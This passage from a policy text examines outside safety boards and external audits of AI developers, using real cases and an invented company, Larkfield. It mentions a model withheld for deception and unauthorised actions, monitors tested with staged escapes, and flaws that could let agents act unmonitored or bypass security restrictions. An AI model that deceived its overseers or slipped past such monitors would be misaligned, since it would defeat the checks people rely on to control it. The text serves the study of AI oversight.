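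In May 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to reduce the committee's work to the minimum the law requires. He could not abolish the committee by order alone, because Congress had written it into law.

### NASA before and after Columbia

Congress set up the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. NASA's administrator appointed its nine members. The panel could advise NASA but could not stop a flight. In 2002 its former chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about shuttle safety. The New York Times later reported that NASA had removed five of the nine members after the panel's warnings. NASA said it wanted fresh expertise.

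On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of foam had hit the wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to see it as a maintenance problem. During the mission, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA's safety staff had attended key meetings without challenging the managers, and that they were funded by the programme they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority, with separate funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule, to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them. All nine members of NASA's safety advisory panel resigned in September 2003, after critics said the panel had been ineffective.

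NASA then gave its engineering and safety chiefs more independence. In June 2006 both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, and they put their objections in writing. They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely, which is weak evidence that Griffin was right, but everyone knew who had objected and why, and who had made the decision.

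### The pathogen committee that saw three projects

From December 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services required a special review before it funded work that was "reasonably anticipated" to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. A committee of federal officials advised the funding agency, which made the final decision. In its first five years, the committee reviewed only three projects.

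The committee could review only what the funding agency's staff referred to it. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for a clearer standard for "reasonably anticipated". One grant that never reached the committee paid for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had decided the work fell outside the definition, but told the grantee, EcoHealth Alliance, to report at once if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses in the experiments were too distant from the one behind Covid-19 to have been its source.

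Three projects in five years could mean that scientists proposed very little dangerous work, or that staff read the definition narrowly. The committee could not tell which, because it did not see the proposals that staff had kept back.

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has stronger formal powers than any of these boards. When OpenAI (2024) set it up, the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of its leading members. He left the committee that September.

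In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. A public benefit corporation has a public mission as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object, on certain conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) makes the Safety and Security Committee part of the nonprofit and lets it halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. A contract must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. When the company's directors decide these matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

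The committee's chair, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, may attend every meeting of the company's board but can't be one of its directors. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit had a year to have at least one more director who wasn't on the company's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, met this condition by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the committee. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page critical of OpenAI, Kolter and Christiano are the only two of the foundation's 11 directors who aren't on the company's board. The committee's other members therefore also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

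The foundation can dismiss the company's directors. But in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, argues that the overlap between their boards significantly undermines this power, since most of the directors would be dismissing themselves.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, now provides a little evidence. Kolter said that the committee had formally requested two delays, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback.

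The coalition notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used these powers. It found no public evidence of dedicated oversight staff, though the committee's members are part-time directors. OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell whether the committee must approve a training run. This matters because the Hugging Face breach happened during internal testing, when power over releases would not have helped. The public also doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier containment failures.

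In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge developers by behaviour they can verify, and he does not ask the public to rely on his presence on the board.

### Anthropic's trust and Google's council

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust gives outsiders power through company law. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. The trust's special class of shares lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. This right is easier to enforce than a contract, but the trust has no direct power to stop a model. Trustees who object to a release would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which is slow when a launch is a week away. A large enough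 majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Other companies may rely more on committees of directors, which the White House Accord calls for.

In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member council of outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. Employees protested against the inclusion of the president of a conservative think tank, another member resigned, and Google closed the council just over a week after announcing it. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, also describes the outside board of Axon, which makes Tasers. Nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022 after Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Axon paused the project, so the resignations may have helped, but a board can only use mass resignation once.

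### What outsiders could have added to the GPT-6.1 Astra decision

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had shown deception and taken unauthorised actions in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It was more persistent than earlier models, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The announcement came a day before the company's annual developer conference, when a new model would have been especially welcome.

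To its credit, management stopped the release itself, so an outside veto would have made no difference. But a board could have established what "the bar" was, whether OpenAI had set it before the tests, and whether GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, would have met it. It could also have asked who inside the company was still allowed to use the withheld model. Neither CBS News nor NPR reports an answer or mentions any involvement by the Safety and Security Committee.

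Outside reviewers would add more when a company decides to release a model than when it withholds one. The public heard about the model that OpenAI withheld, but it doesn't hear about models that barely passed. OpenAI also made this decision under unusual scrutiny, a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A board that saw every release could judge whether the company applied the same standard when it faced less scrutiny. When GPT-6.2 Astra followed, such a board could have published the new model's results on the same tests beside those of the model that failed.

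### Choosing members and paying them

Managers should not be able to remove members of the board that reviews their decisions. An outside committee can choose the first members, and the board can then fill its own vacancies. Long single terms help because members don't need to please the company to be reappointed. Members should be dismissed only for misconduct or neglect, and only if most of the other members agree.

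A board for a frontier developer needs people who understand AI, computer security and biological weapons, and at least one who has run a hazardous plant. Members should not own the company's shares or do business with it. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both OpenAI boards in 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This doesn't show that either is biased, but a charter can avoid the question by excluding such people. Excluding everyone who has ever worked for a developer would rule out many of the best experts, so a two-year waiting period after they leave is a reasonable compromise.

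Axon paid the members of its ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting. That might cover a few days of work, but checking a safety case could take weeks. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which rules on what users may post, through a trust that it funds several years ahead. A developer that did the same could not cut the board's budget after an unwelcome report.

### What the board must see

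The pathogen committee's small caseload is a good reason not to let staff decide case by case what to refer. Instead, a system's class can trigger the referral automatically. The board should also be able to choose to review any other system, and auditors should check whether a sample of the systems it hasn't reviewed were classified correctly.

For the most dangerous systems, the board needs the review documents before training starts, when stopping is least disruptive and there is no model to steal. It should get the full test results, the findings of any embedded assessors and every written dissent, rather than management's summary. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a board could also be a trusted contact for whistleblowers, who might tell it about documents it never received.

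### Whether the board should have a veto

A board that can only advise may be ignored, as the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists were. A veto gives managers a reason to bring good evidence long before any vote. Wrongly approving a training run could kill thousands of people, which is far worse than the money and time lost by wrongly stopping one.

There are also serious arguments against giving the board a veto. The executive responsible for a risk can blame the board for approving it. Board members may refuse too often if they would be blamed for a disaster but never for a lost benefit. Delaying a model can do harm if it would have found security flaws before criminals did, or if a more careless rival takes the lead. A company that fears its board may appoint docile members and tell them little, which could make the board a weaker check than a trusted adviser would be.

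A veto that the company's directors can override meets most of these objections, provided that overriding it is slow, public and difficult. The work stops by default, but a mistaken review board can't block it forever, and named directors take responsibility if it goes ahead. Only a public regulator could restrain directors determined to take a terrible risk.

### Dissent, publication and replies

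Dissenting members should sign their reasons and state what evidence would change their minds. This gives the company specific concerns to address and lets later investigators check whether the warning was right.

The board should publish its decisions and choose for itself what to leave out, such as details that would help an attacker. It should also publish how many systems it reviewed each year and how many it stopped. With such figures, outsiders would have learned much sooner how few cases the pathogen committee handled, and they could answer some of the questions about OpenAI's committee.

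Each recommendation also needs a named person who must answer it by a fixed date. Ebersole's question about the gauge was a good one, but nobody had to act on it.

### A charter for Larkfield

Larkfield adopts the following invented charter and writes it into its certificate of incorporation.

1. The board has seven members, who serve single five-year terms. A committee without Larkfield employees chooses the first seven, and the board fills later vacancies. Members may not own Larkfield shares, do business with it, or have worked for any frontier developer in the past two years. Five members can dismiss a colleague for misconduct or neglect, but never for a vote.
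2. Larkfield pays three years' budget in advance into a separate fund, which employs four full-time staff for the board.
3. The board reviews every Class 3 or Class 4 system before internal deployment, and every Class 4 system before training as well. It may call in any other system.
4. Larkfield delivers the safety case, the full test results, the audit findings and all written dissents at least 30 days before a vote. If anything is missing, the 30 days start again.
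5. Work may start only if five members approve. Members who vote against it have five working days to state what evidence would change their minds.
6. Any two members can halt a system for 72 hours, within which the full board must meet.
7. The chief executive answers each recommendation in writing within ten working days, and either names the person who will carry it out or explains the refusal. Without an answer, the work stops.
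8. Larkfield's directors may override a refusal by a three-quarters majority. They must publish their reasons and wait 30 days before the work starts.
9. The board publishes its votes, reasons and dissents within 30 days, leaving out only what would help an attacker or expose trade secrets. Each year it also publishes the number of reviews, refusals and overrides.

The fifth article requires five votes for approval, which makes the board stricter than a simple majority would. Suppose each of the seven members has a 1 in 5 chance of missing a serious flaw in a plan, and the same chance of objecting to a sound plan. If members judge independently and four votes are enough, the board approves about 3.3% of flawed plans and blocks about 3.3% of sound ones. If approval takes five votes, the board approves only about 0.5% of flawed plans but blocks about 15% of sound ones. For a system that could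 kill more than 1,000 people, the lower risk of approving a flawed plan justifies the extra delays. The benefit shrinks if all the members rely on the same misleading summary, because they then tend to make the same mistake, so the charter gives them the full results and their own staff.

### A split vote before a training run

Larkfield now wants to train Kestrel, an invented successor to Heron. Its analysts provisionally put Kestrel in Class 4. Larkfield delivers the file on 1 March, and the board votes on 31 March. Four members approve. The other three object that Larkfield's monitors caught only half of the escapes it staged with Heron. Approval takes five votes, so the run can't start.

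Within five working days, the three dissenters ask for 200 new staged escapes, designed by people who did not build the monitors, and want at least 95% of them caught. The chief executive could ask the directors to override the board, but the directors would have to explain publicly why they were going ahead with monitors that missed half the escapes, and would still have to wait 30 days. She accepts the recommendation and assigns the head of security to carry it out.

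Engineers rebuild the monitors, which then catch 194 of the 200 staged escapes, or 97%. Larkfield delivers the new results, and after another 30 days the board votes again. Two of the three dissenters change their votes, which makes six in favour, and the run starts. The last dissenter still objects because people designed all the staged escapes, and Kestrel might find a method none of them thought of. The board publishes her objection with its decision, and at her suggestion it recommends that Larkfield pause the run halfway and retest the monitors with the partly trained model. The chief executive has ten working days to answer.

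## Running an external audit of an AI developer

The review board at Larkfield, the invented developer, let the Kestrel training run start after the company reported that its rebuilt monitors had caught 194 of 200 staged escapes. Larkfield's own staff ran those trials and counted the results. If they had discarded a dozen failures as technical faults, the board would probably never have found out. An external auditor would ask for the raw results, including any discarded ones, and then stage new escapes of its own.

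### Model evaluations and audits

Most outside testing of AI has examined models rather than companies. OpenAI arranged for outside teams to test GPT-5's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive people, evade oversight, plan laboratory work and attack computer systems. Each team used its own methods and reached a conclusion about a particular capability. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many earlier tests had treated models like chatbots, which is a poor way to study an agent that can run code.

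A model evaluation can show that a model is good at breaking into networks, but not whether anyone at the company would notice if it did so. Apollo Research argues that the danger often depends both on the model and on how the company monitors it and responds to worrying behaviour. Suppose testers find that Heron, Larkfield's current model, hardly ever leaves its sandbox, and auditors then discover that one team has been running Heron on a server with no monitors. The testers were right about Heron, but Larkfield could still miss dangerous behaviour on that server.

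An audit examines the organisation as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They warn against judging a whole company from a test of one component. METR took a company-wide view in its *Frontier Risk Report*, and designed the exercise so that it could be repeated periodically, whether or not a developer was about to release a model.

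### Agreeing on the claims and the scope

Auditors start by writing down what the developer claims. In its principles for embedded evaluations, Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. "Our monitoring is robust" is too vague to falsify. "Our monitors record every action by every agent inside the company" is better because a single unrecorded action would refute it.

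Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer needs to be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the people and systems that align and control it. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that the developer would detect it if the model reasoned about subversion.

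A company could pass an audit of its claims by claiming very little, so auditors also need a standard to judge it against. Brundage and colleagues propose comparing the company's systems and practices with its own policies, the regulations that apply to it, and the best practice in its industry.

The two sides then agree which systems, teams and dates the audit covers. A narrow scope can make a true report misleading. In a letter to OpenAI about the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week. Researchers later discovered nearly 20,000 posts. An auditor who finds nothing in one week of data can't rule out problems in other weeks, so auditors need the right to widen the scope when a lead falls outside it.

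### Access, tests and interviews

Next, the auditors need access. In an October proposal quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR said outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That includes the models' training code and the company's simulation tools.

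Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures, rather than just check the ones the company prefers, and to protect those measures from gaming. A developer that knows exactly which escape routes the auditors will try can block those and leave the others open.

Auditors should also draw their own samples. Larkfield's engineers gave Heron 180,000 tasks in six weeks. If auditors read 3,000 of these at random and find no unauthorised action, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000, so as many as 180 tasks could still contain one. A targeted search would also help, for example of every task in which Heron used a password.

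Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, but what they reveal depends heavily on who is interviewed. Suppose that 30 of the 300 engineers who use Heron know about an incident that never reached the official log. If auditors pick 20 engineers at random, they have about an 89% chance of including at least one who knows. If Larkfield picks the 20, the chance could be zero, and the auditors couldn't tell. Auditors also need to let people who are not on the interview list speak to them privately.

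### Corrections, publication and expiry

The company reads a draft before publication. Brundage and colleagues propose giving it a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without undue influence on the conclusions. For example, if the auditors wrote that a monitor was off for nine days when it was off for only two, Larkfield should be able to show them the log, but it shouldn't be able to soften their judgment from "inadequate" to "evolving".

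Companies also want time to fix what auditors find before it is published. OpenAI included this delay in the seven principles for outside assessors it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could use, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a warning, because publishing that finding doesn't help criminals.

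The audit report should state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Brundage and colleagues would allow sensitive details to be left out of the public version, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full text.

The conclusions also need an expiry condition. AI systems change so often that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding come with a list of its assumptions and lapse automatically when one of them fails. They also recommend periodic reviews of slow-changing things such as safety culture, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

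### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can both report that a company's monitors work, even if one inspected them and the other only read the company's description. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell these audits apart. Staff of Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, helped write the paper, and all three organizations would probably get more work if companies adopted the levels.

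| Level | How far auditors rely on the company | What the audit can support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of current practice, and a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Less, because they see more non-public information | A broader view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Less still | Conclusions about the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
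| AAL-4 | Least of all | Ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose Larkfield claims that no agent escaped last quarter. Auditors at AAL-1 might test a copy of Heron that Larkfield supplies and read its incident summary, which could take only a few weeks. They would probably miss an escape that the summary left out. At AAL-2 they might examine the raw logs and interview engineers, which takes longer and should catch honest mistakes and careless omissions. A manager who had deleted the right log entries in advance could still fool them.

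To rule out such deception at AAL-4, auditors would need proof that the logs are complete, that the copy of Heron they tested is the one engineers use, and that no unrecorded copy is running elsewhere. They would also have to keep checking, since someone could alter the records after they left. Proving all this to outsiders without exposing the company's secrets is still largely a research problem. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels neither technically nor organisationally feasible yet, and want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to fund research that could make them so. They also want the leading developers to run early pilots.

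For now, the public can't expect an audit to catch a company determined to cheat. An AAL-2 audit would still be a large improvement, because many failures in other industries involved records that were on file and available to anyone who asked, such as TÜV SÜD's low factor of safety for the Brumadinho dam.

### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access. On 12 September Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too.

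Anthropic seems to have come closest to keeping its promise. The METR staff who work there have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR has also published at least one finding that was awkward for the company, its November estimate of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Nobody could have made that estimate from Anthropic's public products. NPR reported that the estimate raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI on its own.

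Google and Meta have given outside reviewers more limited access. Both joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's exercise of February and March, and let METR read their internal models' raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and each company then approved which of its confidential information could appear in the public report. xAI did not take part.

### What two researchers found inside OpenAI

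OpenAI had tried a small version of the idea before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building.

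METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex coding agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither group verified the patches.

Two people took only three weeks to find flaws that OpenAI's own staff had apparently missed, which seems to be a strong argument for giving outside reviewers access. The public learned much less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report while METR and Redwood published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers had no right to disclose the redacted material independently. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

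### OpenAI's November assessments

On 16 November OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments, with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI promised assessors access to some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

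| Assessor | What it examines | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints (versions saved partway through training), training data, monitoring records, authorised staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests and monitors may have missed | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
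| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models and tests, transcripts, safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people to OpenAI for four months. They are to test the four claims about subversion that Apollo proposed in October, and to publish one report on training and another on tests, internal use and detection. They can query intermediate checkpoints and see how training rewarded a model's actions. OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that it agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

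OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to redact material, including the evidence behind a finding.

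*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes giving Transluce six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. It sends the full findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, where it can also take disputes over access or redactions. The two organisations intend to follow up with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

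METR may set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run and the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have tentatively agreed on a broader test of OpenAI's monitors, but not yet on its scope.

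Goodfire is the least like an auditor because it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some results. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't mainly meant to show outsiders whether OpenAI's claims are true.

OpenAI's protocols provide for disclosure of conflicts of interest, a period of responsible disclosure before publication, and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before they move between a company and the organisation that assesses it.

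### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An ordinary employee can do both, and Von Arx argued that talking to staff helps outsiders find their blind spots. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and can give each of them different terms. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

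Mowshowitz calls the four assessments reasonable and worth having, but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. This may be the biggest gap. The assessors will study models, tests and monitors, while auditors of the organisation would also examine what managers did with the results.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn say the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

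OpenAI replied by pointing to the lack of standards for such work. It also said that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

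In early December the dispute moved to the access Apollo was actually getting. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and that he was disappointed Apollo had tried to influence decisions while talks were still under way. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both men and a Nightingale memo that judged the access insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

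If Meinke's description is accurate, Nightingale is right, because three of Apollo's four claims concern tests, internal use and the detection of subversive reasoning, and nobody can settle those by examining part of one model's training. Chen referred to "initial" access, which suggests that more might follow, so OpenAI could still fix this.

OpenAI's point about the lack of a standard is fair, and a first attempt at something this new was bound to be limited. But that lack doesn't explain why assessors can't read Slack. Altman had already set a standard by promising the access an employee has, and the November terms fall well below it. Those terms probably support conclusions at about AAL-1. The assessors see the kind of confidential material that AAL-2 requires, but OpenAI selects much of it, and nobody is examining the company as a whole.

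One improvement since the summer is that Apollo and Transluce can both tell the public how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not freely do. The public dispute in December may be an early benefit of this freedom.

### Security objections to deep access

AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to The Straits Times. The worry is reasonable, since METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator who learned an unpublished training method at one could accidentally reveal it at the other. Every extra account created for evaluators is also another target for hackers who want to steal a model's weights.

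These risks justify precautions. Auditors can work on the developer's premises and devices, as METR and Redwood did, and query a model without holding a copy of its weights. An auditing firm can assign separate teams to rival developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

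They also suggest that an AI system could summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. This is a weaker solution, because AI summaries can be unreliable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach, wrote that the AI agents the researchers used for analysis often left out key details or were wrong or overconfident. An auditor who relied on such summaries would need to check a sample of them against the originals.

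An external audit adds few people to those who already have access. If 300 Larkfield engineers use Heron, five auditors increase the number of people who could leak something by less than 2%. Auditors see more of the company than most engineers do, so the risk could increase by more than that, but it would have to increase by far more to outweigh the benefit of checking a Class 4 system.

A developer can also use security as a pretext for withholding data. Apollo's terms forbid OpenAI from withholding data just because it is embarrassing, but Apollo can't judge the reason for withholding a document it hasn't seen. A third party who is already allowed to see everything can check the reason for the auditors. At Larkfield, the review board's staff could read a withheld document and tell the auditors whether the stated reason is genuine.

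### An audit plan for Larkfield

Larkfield wants its engineers to start using Kestrel as soon as training ends. Kestrel is in Class 4, so it needs an external audit first, and the board must have the findings at least 30 days before it votes. In this invented plan, five auditors spend ten weeks at Larkfield and aim for AAL-2.

| Claim | Test | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward Kestrel for evading its monitors | Search for evasion that earned a high score, and question several checkpoints | Reward code, training transcripts, checkpoints, a log of changes to the run |
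| The monitors record every action by every internal agent | Compare the monitors' log with network and computing records kept by another team | A list of all deployments, network logs, computing records |
| The monitors catch at least 95% of escapes | Stage 200 new escapes without warning the monitoring team | Raw results of Larkfield's own 200 trials, including discarded ones |
| No agent exceeded its permissions during Heron's internal use | Read 3,000 random tasks and every task that used a password | Task transcripts, access logs, incident reports |
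| Managers act on safety warnings | Follow 20 warnings from the first report to the final decision | Incident tickets, minutes, written dissents, staff messages |

Larkfield's monitors caught 194 of 200 escapes, which is too few to support the claim of 95%. Monitors with a true catch rate of exactly 95% would do at least that well about 12% of the time. The auditors therefore require 196 out of 200, which such monitors would reach by luck less than 3% of the time.

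The auditors choose 20 engineers at random and interview them without managers present. They also give every employee a private way to contact the audit team. They can follow a lead outside the agreed scope if they tell the board why.

Larkfield may refuse a request only if granting it would create a security risk, break the law or be technically impossible, and it must give its reason in writing within five working days. The public report must disclose

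- every system, team or period that Larkfield excluded from the audit;
- every record that it withheld or supplied only as a summary;
- every test that it did not allow;
- the number of employees whom the auditors asked to interview and could not, and how many they saw only with a manager present;
- every auditor whom Larkfield rejected;
- the subject of each redaction and its effect on the conclusions.

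For each refusal, the report also records Larkfield's reason and whether the board's staff accepted it. If a refusal removes evidence that a claim depends on, the auditors mark the claim "unverified". They can't mark it as passed just because they found nothing wrong in the records they did see.

Larkfield, for example, refuses to hand over the security team's messages because they contain passwords. The auditors offer to read them on site with the passwords blacked out. Larkfield agrees, except for messages from July, which it says concern a legal dispute. The board's staff read those messages and find that only about a third concern the dispute. Larkfield still refuses to release the rest, so the report describes the disagreement and marks the claim about managers as unverified for July.

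Larkfield has ten working days to correct factual errors, and the auditors publish a list of the changes they make. If they find a security hole, they withhold the technical details for 30 days but still send their conclusion to the board on time. They test each repair themselves before reporting that Larkfield has fixed the problem.

The conclusions expire after six months, or sooner if Larkfield retrains Kestrel, changes the monitors, gives Kestrel new permissions or discovers a serious incident. Five weeks after the report, an engineer asks to connect Kestrel to the payroll system. The auditors have never checked whether the monitors cover that system, so the engineer has to wait until they check.

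## Keeping auditors independent of the companies they audit

The five auditors at Larkfield, the invented developer, could follow every step of their plan and still write a less critical report than the evidence warrants if they hope Larkfield will hire them again. Most audit markets use the auditee-pays model, in which the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

### How the client's money bends the findings

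A company can hire a firm with a reputation for leniency, or replace one that refuses to sign, as Vale did before the Brumadinho collapse. Once hired, an auditor wants to be hired again the next year. Suppose the Larkfield audit earns an auditing firm $1 million of profit a year, and the firm expects nine more years of work. If an adverse finding gives it an even chance of losing the client, reporting honestly would cost it $4.5 million on average. If there is only a 1 in 20 chance that anyone will discover a softened report, the penalty would have to exceed $90 million to make softening the report unprofitable. The policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, notes that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined just $745,000.

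Tail risks make discovery even less likely, because a quiet year usually follows a bad audit as well as a good one.

Side work raises the stakes. An auditing firm that also sells the client consultancy has more to lose from an argument about the audit.

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer can still be under pressure. Developers take part voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators may avoid unwelcome findings for fear of losing access to future models. If the developer also controls publication, the evaluator may tone down a finding to get permission to publish it. This can happen without conscious dishonesty, because people who work closely with a client tend to adopt the client's views.

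### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that different incentives produce more honest audits comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. The rules already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

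The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks.
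- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

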